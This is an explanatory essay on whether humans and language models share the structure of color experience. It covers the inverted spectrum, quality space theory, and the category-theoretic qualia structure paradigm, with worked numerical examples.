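# Comparing the structure of color experience in humans and language models

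## Similarity judgments, color spaces and the inverted spectrum

The structure of color experience is the pattern of similarities and differences among the colors a subject sees. To most people, for example, orange looks more like red than like blue, and purple looks like something between red and blue. Psychologists represent this pattern as a quality space, in which qualities are placed closer together if they are more alike or harder to tell apart. Some philosophers, called structuralists about experience, hold that these relations make an experience what it is. Strong structuralists think the relations determine everything about the experience, while weak structuralists think they determine part of it.

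If either form is right, comparing two subjects' color similarities is a way of comparing what they experience. Since 2023 researchers have run such comparisons between groups of people, and between people and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compares the color ratings of several hundred people with those of two OpenAI models, using a method that does not assume that one side's red matches the other's. The method avoids that assumption because of the inverted spectrum, a puzzle more than three centuries old.

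### The inverted spectrum

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke imagined two men looking at the same flowers. A violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in the other's, and vice versa. Both call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, because both learned the words from the same flowers. They sort flowers identically and never disagree over a description. Locke thought that nobody could discover the difference, since "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". He doubted that people really differ this way, but raised the case to show that neither man's idea of blue would be false.

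Philosophers now call this the inverted spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the qualia are swapped, not the spectrum or the flowers. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

Qualia are inverted when two subjects behave alike but their experiences are systematically swapped. The usual modern version rotates the circle of hues by half a turn, swapping red with green and blue with yellow. A woman with inverted qualia calls a tomato red, but when she looks at it she has the experience other people have when they look at grass. An eighth of a turn would presumably be detectable from her descriptions, because she would see orange where others see pure red, and orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow while pure red doesn't look like a mixture.

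Alien qualia are experiences whose qualities no human has. The standard example, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is the experience of a bat navigating by echolocation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, humans cannot even imagine what this is like, if it is like anything. In an inversion, by contrast, both subjects have the same set of qualities but differ in which quality goes with which object. Alien qualities may or may not relate to each other as human ones do. For example, a creature could have a whole circle of alien hues spaced exactly like ours.

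Qualia are absent when a system functions as if it had experiences but has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes an example by the philosopher Ned Block in which the population of China reproduces the workings of his brain for a while. The people pass messages to one another by satellite, as neurons pass signals, and an artificial body supplies the input. Block argued that the nation as a whole would feel nothing beyond what its individual citizens feel.

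All these cases are problems for functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. On a simplified functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. The view is attractive because it allows that a Martian made of silicon could be in pain too, if one of its states played this role. But it also implies that two systems with the same functional organization must have the same experiences, so a single possible exception would refute it.

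The woman with inverted qualia would be a counterexample to functionalism if her states had the same causes and effects as everyone else's, and Block's nation would be one if it felt nothing. Bats are not a counterexample, because echolocation plays a different causal role from anything in a human. Alien qualia would threaten functionalism only in a being that functioned just like a human but had experiences with no human counterpart. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) notes that some philosophers raise this objection about machines, conceding that a suitably organized robot might be conscious but holding that its experiences might still be quite different from ours. He counts this as a form of the inverted qualia objection. All these objections arise because a causal role is a set of relations, and a full list of relations seems to leave open which qualities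 stand in them, or whether any do.

Functionalists answer that a case can be described without contradiction and still be impossible. Gold, for example, could not have had an atomic number other than 79, though nobody could discover this by reasoning alone. Sydney Shoemaker, who did much to popularize inversion cases, accepted that they are possible but rejected absent qualia, arguing that their possibility would give people reason to doubt that they themselves feel anything. Chalmers grants that both cases are intelligible and perhaps logically possible, but argues that neither can occur under the actual laws of nature. On his view, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious being has the same experiences. He supports this with thought experiments that he says fall short of proof.

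### From ratings to a color space

Locke thought the inversion could not be detected because he considered one flower at a time. Two people who agree on the name of every flower might still disagree about which flowers look alike, and researchers can measure this disagreement.

Kawakita and colleagues began by showing participants two colors at a time and asking how different they looked, from 0 for very similar to 7 for very different. They averaged each pair's ratings across everyone in a group and put the averages in a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different people judge each pair of items to be. Their 93 colors make 4,278 distinct pairs. Four colors make only six, few enough to work through by hand, so the example below uses four colors, with ratings invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

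| Invented ratings | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map by finding positions for the points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. In this example, red and yellow sit side by side on a sheet of paper, 4 units apart. Green is 5 units from red and 3 from yellow, and because 3, 4 and 5 are the sides of a right triangle, it goes straight above yellow. Blue is 3 units from red and 5 from yellow, so it goes straight above red. This puts it 4 units from green, which matches the table. The four colors form a rectangle, with red and green at opposite ends of one diagonal and yellow and blue at opposite ends of the other.

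A computer gets there by algebra. In the classical version it squares every dissimilarity *d*, subtracts the average of the row and the average of the column, adds the average of the whole table, and multiplies by −½. All these averages are 12.5 here, so the entry for red and yellow becomes −½(16 − 12.5 − 12.5 + 12.5) = −1.75. The new table holds the products of the points' coordinates, and from its main axes (its eigenvectors, in the language of matrices) the computer recovers the positions:

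- red (−2, −1.5)
- yellow (2, −1.5)
- green (2, 1.5)
- blue (−2, 1.5)

Multiplying red's coordinates by yellow's and adding the products gives −4 + 2.25, which is −1.75 again. Real ratings never fit this neatly, so the researcher has to choose how many dimensions to allow and accept some misfit. Other versions of the method preserve only the order of the dissimilarities, from smallest to largest.

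Giving the rectangle a half turn swaps red with green and yellow with blue, but leaves every distance the same. This is a small version of Locke's puzzle, because someone whose experiences were swapped in this way would give exactly the ratings in the table. Mathematicians call a rearrangement that leaves all the relations unchanged an automorphism. The invented table has two more, apart from leaving everything in place. One swaps red with yellow and green with blue, and the other swaps red with blue and yellow with green.

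Small irregularities in the ratings destroy these symmetries. If the rating for blue and red rises from 3 to 4, the half turn fails because it swaps that pair with yellow–green, which is still at 3. The exchange of red with yellow and green with blue fails for the same reason. (The four points also no longer fit on a plane; blue has to sit about 2.5 units above the other three.) The exchange of red with blue and yellow with green survives this change, but it fails if the rating for red and green also rises from 5 to 6. After both changes, no exchange of these four colors leaves the ratings the same. Whether human color experience could be inverted without detection therefore depends partly on how asymmetric the real color space is.

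### How lopsided human color space is

The real space has three dimensions, which are hue, lightness and saturation (the vividness of a color). Researchers specify points in it in several ways. A hex code describes a color for a screen by its amounts of red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 255, so the violet #8000FF has red at 128, green at 0 and blue at 255. Munsell chips are painted samples that the painter Albert Munsell ordered by hue, lightness and saturation, in steps he tried to make look equal. CIELAB is a standard color space that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976. It has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and its designers meant distances in it to match the differences people perceive.

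Hues form a circle, although the wavelengths of light run along a line from short to long. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) uses this contrast to show that a quality space may not mirror the physical one, which is why psychologists have to ask people which colors look similar.

The hue circle is asymmetrical, so rotating it by half a turn would produce detectable differences in color judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, yellows reach their greatest saturation at a higher lightness than blues do. A woman with Locke's inversion but otherwise normal judgment would therefore say that the most vivid shades she calls blue are lighter than the most vivid shades she calls yellow. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The inversion would map several bluish reds onto a single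 yellowish green, so she would fail to distinguish samples that other people can tell apart.

The psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out inversions that avoid the first difficulty, such as reversing only red and green, though the unequal number of hue steps still counts against that one. So Locke's version is probably wrong as a claim about human beings, and its best-known successors are in doubt. Block and Shoemaker reply that this hardly matters for the philosophical argument. If there could be creatures with a symmetrical color space, functionalism would have to be true of them too, and their color experience could be inverted. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that there could be such creatures, because they hold that every possible quality space is asymmetrical.

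### Language models, embeddings and layers

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers train it on a huge body of text, adjusting the settings so that it better predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Further training enables it to answer questions. A text-only model has never received light or images, so anything in it that concerns color comes from words and from symbols such as hex codes. A multimodal model also takes in other material, usually images. Kawakita and colleagues tried both kinds of input, giving GPT-4 the colors as hex codes and GPT-4 Vision the colors as patches.

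The model represents each word or word fragment as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. (The positions that multidimensional scaling produced for the four colors are also embeddings, with two numbers each; a large model's embeddings have thousands.) The model then processes the lists in stages called layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The word "orange" starts with the same list in a sentence about fruit and in a sentence about paint, but its lists in the two sentences become more different with successive layers.

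Researchers can get a dissimilarity matrix from a model in two ways. They can ask it for ratings, as they would ask a person, or they can measure the distances between the lists of numbers that represent the colors at some layer. The two matrices may not agree.

Either kind of matrix contains far less information than a functional organization does. It records how different certain colors count as being, but leaves out what causes the states in question and nearly everything they cause. Two systems could therefore have identical matrices and little else in common. A pocket calculator can also produce such a matrix from CIELAB coordinates, and nobody thinks the calculator sees colors. A match between two people, who both plainly have experiences, raises the question of whether those experiences are the same, while a match between a person and a model also raises the question of whether the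 model has any. The views that follow disagree about what a shared similarity structure implies about two systems' experiences.

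## Quality space theory: experiences placed by what can be told apart

If someone can tell two paint samples apart by looking, it seems they must experience them slightly differently. Quality space theory starts from this idea. Its supporters are structuralists who map a person's color experiences by testing which colors the person can tell apart and which look alike to them. The philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal have developed the theory since the early 1990s. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, combined a version of it with a claim about the brain.

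In *Sensory Qualities*, Clark (1993) argued that the sciences of the senses already had a sound strategy for explaining how things look or feel. They derive a quality space from what people can discriminate, then look for the states of the nervous system that occupy its places. Clark was answering the many philosophers who think no such explanation is possible, because it would have to explain facts about qualities in terms that do not mention qualities.

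Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, borrows an idea from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to explain what such a space contains. A sensation of a red apple has a property, written red\*, that makes the apple look red, though the sensation itself is not red. At the outset we know only that red\*, green\* and the other such properties resemble and differ from one another in the same pattern as the colors of objects. In a passage that Lyre quotes, Clark says the best available definition of orange would be something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow and complementary to turquoise. Red, yellow and turquoise would then need definitions of the same kind. He concludes: "Qualitative properties seem to be intrinsic properties, but they are not." An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its relations to other things.

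Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, thinks relations also let us describe qualities that seem indescribable. When asked what qualia are, Ned Block once replied with a remark about jazz credited to Louis Armstrong, that anyone who has to ask will never know. Rosenthal thinks this seems right only if we try to describe qualities one at a time. A person who has never seen a certain shade of orange learns a good deal from hearing that it is a little redder than a ripe apricot.

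### From barely different stimuli to a map of qualities

Clark and Rosenthal disagree about what data should go into the map. Clark builds it from similarities among the qualities themselves. Rosenthal begins with physical stimuli. He argues that an experimenter can show the same color twice but cannot make sure that it produces the same quality twice. He adds that people match colors more slowly and less accurately when asked to match how the colors look to them than when asked to match the surfaces.

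Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person if she can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. People's answers vary near this limit, so experimenters set a threshold, such as answering "different" on half the trials. In an invented example, she looks at a yellow light of 580 nanometers and first notices a difference at 581. The experimenter starts again from 581 and finds the next difference at 582.2. Repeating this produces a chain of lights, each barely distinguishable from the last. Changing the brightness, or mixing in white light, starts chains along the other two dimensions. A chain ends where the next change would produce a light she cannot see, and these endpoints form the edge of the map.

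So far the map contains only stimuli. Rosenthal adds qualities using the premise that a person could not tell two stimuli apart if both produced the same quality in her. Stimuli she can tell apart therefore produce different qualities, and the qualities are arranged in the same way as the stimuli. The quality produced by the 581-nanometer light is whatever property of her perception lets her tell that light from its barely different neighbors. How similar two qualities are depends on the number of just noticeable differences between their stimuli.

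The premise is open to doubt, because a person might see that two samples differ without having a distinct quality for each. Samples placed side by side share an edge, and the philosopher Joshua Gert, whom Lyre quotes, points out that cells in the eye can register a contrast across an edge without registering how much light comes from either side. An experimenter could check by separating the samples. If the person can tell them apart only when they touch, that ability would be weak evidence for two qualities. Lyre thinks that registering contrast this way supports structuralism, because it shows that vision works with relations from an early stage.

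The procedure needs no words, so researchers can use it with animals trained to respond differently to different stimuli. It also separates the senses, since no sound is barely distinguishable from a color. But mapping a whole color space one step at a time is impractical, and Rosenthal accepts multidimensional scaling as a shortcut. On his view, similarity ratings like those Kawakita and colleagues collected stand in for the discriminations that determine the space.

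### Qualities nobody is aware of

This procedure doesn't require a person to be aware of what she sees. In a forced-choice test, an experimenter flashes a stimulus, the person says she saw nothing, and the experimenter asks her to guess anyway. If she guesses right more often than chance, she has told the stimuli apart. Rosenthal concludes that she had the corresponding qualities without being conscious of them.

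Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people see the stimulus consciously. Diana Raffman reported that people judged two slightly different colors to be identical, yet registered the difference in a matching task. Arnaud Beauny and colleagues showed participants pictures for less than a thousandth of a second. The participants noticed something but couldn't say what it was, yet they did well above chance when they had to choose an answer. Rosenthal infers that even conscious qualities have aspects that the person is unaware of, and sees no reason why a quality could not be completely unconscious.

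A critic could say that the nervous system handles such discriminations without anything mental happening. Rosenthal replies that the same processing could then explain conscious discrimination too, which would leave conscious qualities with no role, a conclusion he finds hard to accept. The critic might accept it, or might say that conscious seeing helps with other tasks, such as describing a color afterwards. The experiments show that people respond to differences they cannot report, but calling these differences unconscious qualities depends on Rosenthal's decision to define qualities by their role in perception.

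On Rosenthal's account, consciousness adds how things appear to the person. A perception is conscious when it seems to her that she is perceiving something, and an appearance of red is things seeming the way they do when she sees something red. Rosenthal explains this with a theory that a state is conscious when its owner is aware of being in it, but he says his account of qualities doesn't depend on that theory. He treats a sincere verbal report as the best evidence of how things appear. Appearances can also differ from what a person perceives. For example, some people who miss a change in a picture keep reporting the item that is no longer there, even though their visual system has registered the new one.

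Rosenthal does not discuss machines, but his account fairly clearly implies that a machine that perceived colors and could tell apart the same ones as a human would have color qualities arranged like human ones. All its qualities might still be unconscious, in which case there would be nothing it is like to be that machine. A matching quality space would therefore show which qualities the machine had, but not whether any of them were conscious.

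It is harder to say when a machine perceives anything. A colorimeter, which paint shops use to match samples, distinguishes colors but presumably has no mind. If every discrimination requires mental qualities, the colorimeter has them. If only perceptual discrimination does, the theory needs a further test for perception, and counting just noticeable differences does not provide one. A text-only language model has only hex codes to discriminate. Telling #8000FF from #8001FF means distinguishing two strings that differ by one character, even though the two violets would look almost the same on a screen. A model that accepts images could take a version of Rosenthal's test, but rating the difference between two patches from 0 to 7 is a separate task.

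### Lyre: the brain as a mirror of the space

Lyre assumes that a phenomenal experience is fully individuated by its place in a structure of experiences, which makes him a strong structuralist. He also assumes that the structure of neural states mirrors the structure of experiences. Like Rosenthal, he separates the question of which experience a subject has from the question of whether the subject is conscious at all. He answers only the first question, and expects some general mechanism in the brain to account for consciousness.

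He illustrates individuation by place with three otherwise featureless things at distances of 3, 4 and 5 meters from one another. Each has a different pair of distances to the other two, so those distances alone identify it. In an equilateral triangle, every corner has the same pair of distances, so nothing in the structure distinguishes them. Individuation by place therefore works for every element only if the structure has no automorphism except the one that leaves everything where it is.

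To say what mirroring amounts to, Lyre uses a homomorphism, a map from one structure to another that preserves relations. Let *h* assign an experience to each neural state. For every relation *R* among neural states there must be a corresponding relation *S* among experiences, such that

R(a₁, …, aₖ) implies S(h(a₁), …, h(aₖ)).

In a simple example, neural states 1 and 2 both map to red, state 3 maps to orange and state 4 maps to yellow. State 3 is a neighbor of each of the others, and no other pairs are neighbors. The map is a homomorphism if orange is a neighbor of both red and yellow in color experience. Lyre also requires the map to be surjective, meaning that every experience has at least one neural state mapped to it. He does not require an isomorphism, which would pair each experience with exactly one neural state, because brains change over time and different neural states can underlie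 the same color experience.

This definition is weaker than "mirrored" suggests. If red and yellow were also neighbors in experience, with no corresponding link among the neural states, *h* would still be a surjective homomorphism. The brain contains the whole structure of experience only if every relation among experiences also has a neural counterpart. Lyre could add that requirement and still let several neural states map to the same experience.

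Lyre's main evidence comes from brain imaging. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009) found the similarity structure of color space in activity patterns in V4, a visual area of the brain. Lyre notes that such imaging gives no direct access to the groups of neurons that carry the structure. He also offers self-organizing maps, artificial networks in which neighboring units come to respond to similar inputs, as a model of how a brain could develop this arrangement. Other structuralists use the correspondence only to constrain the search for neural correlates of consciousness.

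Lyre also argues that if color qualities were intrinsic and unrelated, their similarities would be hard to explain. A defender of intrinsic qualities can answer that orange resembles red because of what each is like, just as a 3-kilogram weight is more like a 4-kilogram weight than a 9-kilogram one because of the mass each has. Lyre says that he offers no decisive argument. He also has to say which relations count, because of an objection by the mathematician Max Newman that we learn almost nothing about a set of things from its structure alone.

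If the whole structure fixes each experience, a change anywhere in it can alter every other experience. Lyre therefore predicts that people with red-green color deficiency experience every color, including blue, differently from people with typical color vision. Rosenthal rejects this holism because he thinks a quality depends on the stimulus and its nearest neighbors. His view gives no reason to think that a color-atypical person's quality differs wherever she makes the same fine discriminations as everyone else.

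### Symmetry, privacy and what words can convey

Rosenthal also uses quality spaces to argue against inverted qualia. He agrees that an inversion would be detectable in an asymmetrical space. In a symmetrical one, he says, the qualities on one side of the axis would be identical with those on the other, and the space would fold over onto itself. The invented four-color table in the previous section is a problem for this claim. A half turn swaps red and green in that table, but they are 5 units apart. Someone who rates them as that different can tell them apart, so by Rosenthal's own premise they must have different qualities.

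He can keep them distinct because he ties each quality to stimuli, describing the red quality as the one that lets people pick out red objects. But then Locke's two men have the same quality when they look at a marigold, simply because both use it to pick out marigolds. Anyone who thinks their experiences could differ will reject the definition. Lyre concedes that no structuralist argument rules out inversion as a bare metaphysical possibility, though he regards taking it seriously as excessive metaphysics.

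*Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* (Loorits, 2019) describes another argument, about language, as a challenge to theories that locate experience inside the head. According to this argument, we can talk only about things whose defining properties we know from the public world. Entirely private experiences would have no such properties, so we could not talk about them. Since we do talk about our experiences, they cannot be entirely private.

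Loorits, who thinks experiences are structures in the brain, replies that the structure of a private thing can be described publicly. A person can describe her experience by pointing to public things with the same structure, much as a map shows the layout of a town to someone who has never been there. He imagines a woman who dreams of a red tomato and wakes in a world with no tomatoes and nothing red or spherical. The locals would not understand her report, but her dream would still have its felt character.

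This explains well how people communicate about color, and it fits structuralism because what they communicate is structure. But it does not show that experience contains nothing besides structure. Block could accept the whole explanation and still say that words leave out the quality itself. To rule that out, a structuralist needs the further premise that an experience contains nothing beyond what the person having it could convey.

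### Do discrimination and similarity give the same space?

Lyre thinks just noticeable differences are not enough to order experiences, because they cover only pairs of stimuli, and that judgments of similarity are needed too. Rosenthal answers that counting the just noticeable steps between stimuli already gives an order. For weight, Lyre gives the just noticeable difference as about 2 percent, so people can tell 50 grams from 51, and 100 from 102. At that rate there are about 35 steps from 50 grams to 100, and another 35 from 100 to 200. Counting steps makes the two pairs equally different, although the second gap is twice as large in grams.

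Only people can say whether the pairs also feel equally different, and their answer would be a judgment of similarity. If that judgment conflicted with the count, Lyre would have a reason to correct the map, and Rosenthal a reason to distrust the judgment. Clark rejects counting because the distance between barely distinguishable stimuli varies from one part of the space to another. Rosenthal says this variation is minor compared with the faults of any other measure, but gives no figures.

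His complaint about large differences is fair. Everyone agrees that orange is more similar to red than to green, but the question of whether red is more similar to turquoise or to forest green may not have an answer. Researchers can at least ask people twice to see whether their answers are consistent.

*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* takes the opposite view from Rosenthal. In this version of structuralism, researchers need some first-person access, however indirect, to learn the structure of experience, because otherwise they would have nothing to compare the neural structure with. Rosenthal would reply that how things appear depends on what perception can discriminate. But his own examples count against treating discriminations and appearances as interchangeable. If people can distinguish colors that look identical to them, a map of discriminations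 has more places than a map of appearances.

Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, argues that similarity also leaves out how precise an experience is. When a person looks straight at an object, she may see it as crimson. When the same object is at the edge of her vision, she may see it merely as red, without seeing it as any particular shade. The usual model represents each quality as a point, and every point is an exact shade, so no point can represent the less precise experience.

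Precision differs from a dimension such as hue because an experience can be precise about color but imprecise about shape, and experiences in different senses can be equally precise. Lee therefore represents qualities as regions, with larger regions for less precise qualities. He also thinks this breaks the exact match between qualities and the colors of objects, since experiences of color can be imprecise but the colors themselves cannot. This directly challenges Rosenthal's step from a map of stimuli to a map of qualities.

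Rosenthal has since adopted regions himself. A quality that lets a person distinguish only groups of neighboring stimuli gets a larger region than one that lets her distinguish each stimulus from the next. He also allows that how precisely she discriminates stimuli may differ from how precisely they appear to her. This answers much of Lee's objection, but it requires information that distances alone do not supply. A dissimilarity matrix also lacks this information, because it contains only one number for each pair of colors. If the colors are far enough apart, two subjects could give identical ratings even though one sees exact shades and the other sees only a rough red, green or blue.

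## Relations alone: the qualia structure paradigm and the Yoneda lemma

The color comparisons that began in 2023 belong to a research program called the qualia structure paradigm. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, the mathematician Hayato Saigo and their colleagues want to characterize each quale by its relations to all other qualia, without describing it on its own. Rosenthal works out these relations from the stimuli a person can tell apart, but Tsuchiya's group usually asks people how similar their experiences are. The group appeals to a theorem, the Yoneda lemma, to argue that a thing's relations are enough to characterize it.

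Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, point out that other fields often study things through their relations. Astronomers study a black hole through its effects on nearby objects, and some linguists think that a word gets its meaning only from its relations to other words. Asking for comparisons also makes the experiments easier. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, note that rating two colors takes little memory or reasoning and no special vocabulary, whereas hardly anyone can say what redness consists of. Comparisons of faces are harder to interpret, because people may be judging size, color or expression.

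### Categories, arrows and functors

The Yoneda lemma comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose into an arrow from A to C. Composing a chain of three arrows gives the same result whichever neighboring pair we compose first. Every object also has an identity arrow to itself, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged.

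The whole numbers form a category if we draw an arrow from one number to another whenever the first is less than or equal to the second. A category with arrows from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 9 must also have one from 2 to 9, and this one does because 2 is less than 9. Each number has an identity arrow because it is equal to itself.

Two objects A and B are isomorphic if there is an arrow from A to B and another from B to A that undo each other, so that following one and then the other, in either order, is the same as following an identity arrow. Isomorphic objects can still be different. In the category whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions, {a, b, c} and {1, 2, 3} are isomorphic because we can pair off their members.

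In Tsuchiya and Saigo's example, the objects are a person's experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. An arrow connects two experiences if their colors are nearly indistinguishable. If arrows connect all three, the experiences are isomorphic, even though they clearly differ in other ways. They are the same only in the respect that the arrows represent, so which experiences count as the same quale depends on how the researcher defines the arrows.

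A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows while preserving identities and composition. Tsuchiya and Saigo imagine a Ms X, who finds the three reds nearly indistinguishable, and a Mr Y, who easily tells them apart. His category has only identity arrows, so any assignment of his three experiences to hers is a functor, and there are 27 such assignments. There are also three functors in the other direction, each sending all her experiences to one of his. Functors therefore exist in both directions even though the two people see these colors very differently. Tsuchiya and Saigo accept that the existence of a functor is a weak kind of sameness, and they look to stricter kinds for real comparisons.

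### Why an object's arrows determine it

The Yoneda lemma implies that the arrows into an object determine it up to isomorphism. Suppose A and B are objects in the same category, and for every object X we can pair the arrows from X to A one-to-one with the arrows from X to B. Suppose also that the pairing respects composition, which means that if we compose two paired arrows with the same arrow into X, the results are also paired. Then A and B are isomorphic.

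The proof is short:

- The identity arrow on A runs from A to A, so its partner is an arrow from A to B. Call it *f*.
- The identity arrow on B runs from B to B, so it is the partner of some arrow from B to A. Call that one *g*.
- Following *g* and then the identity on A is the same as following *g*. The partner of *g* is therefore *g* followed by *f*. But the partner of *g* is the identity on B, so *g* followed by *f* is the identity on B.
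- The partner of *f* followed by *g* is *f* followed by the identity on B, which is just *f*. The identity on A also has *f* as its partner. Two arrows cannot share a partner, so *f* followed by *g* is the identity on A.

The arrows *f* and *g* undo each other, which is what isomorphism requires.

The proof depends on the arrows between A and B, so their relations to everything else would not be enough. For example, two colors might each differ from gray by 4 and from each other by 6. They are different colors even though their relations to gray match.

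This limits the lemma's use in experiments. Tsuchiya and Saigo apply it to the checker-shadow illusion, a picture in which two squares of the same gray look different because one seems to lie in shadow. They predict that the squares will look the same once all their relations to the rest of the picture match. After they painted the surrounding squares white, Saigo thought the two looked the same, but Tsuchiya could still tell them apart. The prediction is also nearly circular, because the relations that have to match include how similar the two squares look to each other.

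Tsuchiya and Saigo concede that the lemma never gives surprising results when there is at most one arrow between any two objects, and that people can compare these squares directly. They expect the lemma to be more useful where direct comparison is difficult. For example, they would like to know whether red at the edge of vision is the same quale as red at the center. A full set of comparisons would be good evidence, but it would have to include the difficult comparison between the two reds, because the proof relies on it.

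### Arrows that carry degrees of similarity

"Nearly indistinguishable from" is a poor choice of arrow because it does not compose. A long row of paint samples can run from red to yellow with each sample nearly indistinguishable from the next, even though red and yellow are easy to tell apart. *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces* (Le, 2025), a talk by an Oxford mathematician, makes the same point with a cutoff for similarity. Green counts as similar to turquoise, and turquoise to blue, but green does not count as similar to blue.

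Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo (2022), in *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure*, replace the arrows with numbers. In an enriched category, each pair of objects has a value instead of a set of arrows, and here the value is how different the two colors look. The identity arrow becomes a dissimilarity of 0 between a color and itself. Composition becomes addition, with the condition that

d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

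This is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The table below gives invented ratings for three colors.

| Invented ratings | Green | Turquoise | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Turquoise | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Each column is a color's relational profile: (0, 2, 4) for green, (2, 0, 3) for turquoise and (4, 3, 0) for blue. The largest dissimilarity, between green and blue, is 4, which is less than the detour through turquoise, 2 + 3 = 5. The other two pairs have smaller dissimilarities and longer detours, so the whole table satisfies the condition.

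The Yoneda lemma is almost obvious in a table like this. Green's profile has a 0 in green's own row, so any other color with the same profile would also have a 0 there and would look no different from green.

Now suppose someone rates green and blue as 6 apart and leaves the other ratings alone. The direct route is longer than the detour, so the table is no longer an enriched category and the lemma does not apply to it. Two colors with identical profiles still have a dissimilarity of 0, because that part of the result relies only on the zeros on the diagonal. But two colors that look the same could now have different profiles. Someone might rate teal and turquoise as 0 apart, then rate blue as 3 from turquoise and 4 from teal. Going by those ratings, a color's relations would depend on something besides how it looks.

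A researcher could repair the table by replacing each rating with the length of the shortest route, which turns the 6 into a 5. Le discusses the general form of this repair and notes that different sets of relations can lead to the same category. For example, a person who rated green and blue as 7 apart would get the same repaired table as the person who said 6.

A violation may also come from how people use the scale. Someone might experience turquoise as halfway between green and blue, at a distance of 1 from each, but exaggerate large differences and rate the distance between green and blue as 4 instead of 2. The ratings would then violate the inequality even though the experiences do not. The problem doesn't arise in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), which models relative similarity as an ordering without numbers.

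Addition is only one possible rule for composition. Le lists several others for similarities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect similarity. With the "drastic" rule, two steps that both fall short of perfect similarity combine to give 0. The condition then requires only that the direct similarity be at least 0, which it always is. So any table in which each color is perfectly similar to itself and to nothing else forms an enriched category under this rule. We therefore learn little from the claim that qualia form an enriched category unless we also know how their similarities combine.

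Once the rule is fixed as addition, experiments are needed to find out whether people's judgments satisfy it. According to a project description from FQxI, which funds research on foundational questions, the question is open, and Tsuchiya's project will first test whether qualia meet the conditions.

### When the order of the colors matters

So far each pair of colors has had one rating, whichever color comes first. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this assumption in 1977 by reporting that people found North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. An enriched category can accommodate such asymmetry because its definition doesn't require the two directions to have the same value. Each color then has two profiles, one for the values leading to it and one for the values leading away. Multidimensional scaling has more trouble with asymmetry because the distance between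 two points is the same in both directions.

Epping, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments*, looked for order effects with nine hues of equal saturation. Participants saw one color patch for a quarter of a second, then a blank interval of the same length, then a second patch, and rated the difference from 0 to 7. The analysis included 40 people, who each judged every pair in both orders. Order affected 6 of the 36 pairs, but only 2 after a correction for the number of pairs tested. Participants were fairly consistent. The median correlation between their first and second sets of ratings ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 across the three versions of the experiment.

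The same ratings also violated the triangle inequality in places. To account for both findings, Epping and colleagues borrowed a model from the mathematics of quantum theory. The model represents each color as a line through the center of a space, and the participant's state of mind as a vector of length 1. It projects the vector onto the first color's line, then projects the result onto the second color's line. The squared length of the final vector is the model's value for the similarity.

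Suppose the lines for two colors A and B are 45 degrees apart, and the state of mind lies between them, 15 degrees from A and 30 degrees from B. Starting with A gives cos² 15° × cos² 45°, or about 0.47. Starting with B gives cos² 30° × cos² 45°, or about 0.38. The colors therefore seem more similar when A comes first.

The triangle inequality can fail too. If three lines lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, neighboring lines have an overlap of cos² 30° = 0.75, and the outer two have an overlap of cos² 60° = 0.25. If dissimilarity is 1 minus the overlap, it is 0.25 for each neighboring pair and 0.75 for the outer pair, which is more than the sum of the two smaller dissimilarities, 0.5.

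Epping and colleagues fitted several versions of this model and of multidimensional scaling, and favored the quantum approach. They got the asymmetries by making assumptions about the starting state of mind, which could depend on the previous trial, how much attention each color received and how striking it was. These are ordinary psychological influences, and participants also had to remember the first patch while judging the second, so the order effects may come from memory or attention rather than from asymmetry in the color experiences. Only two pairs were clearly affected, so averaging the two orders would probably lose little for most colors, though 40 people may be too few to reveal small effects.

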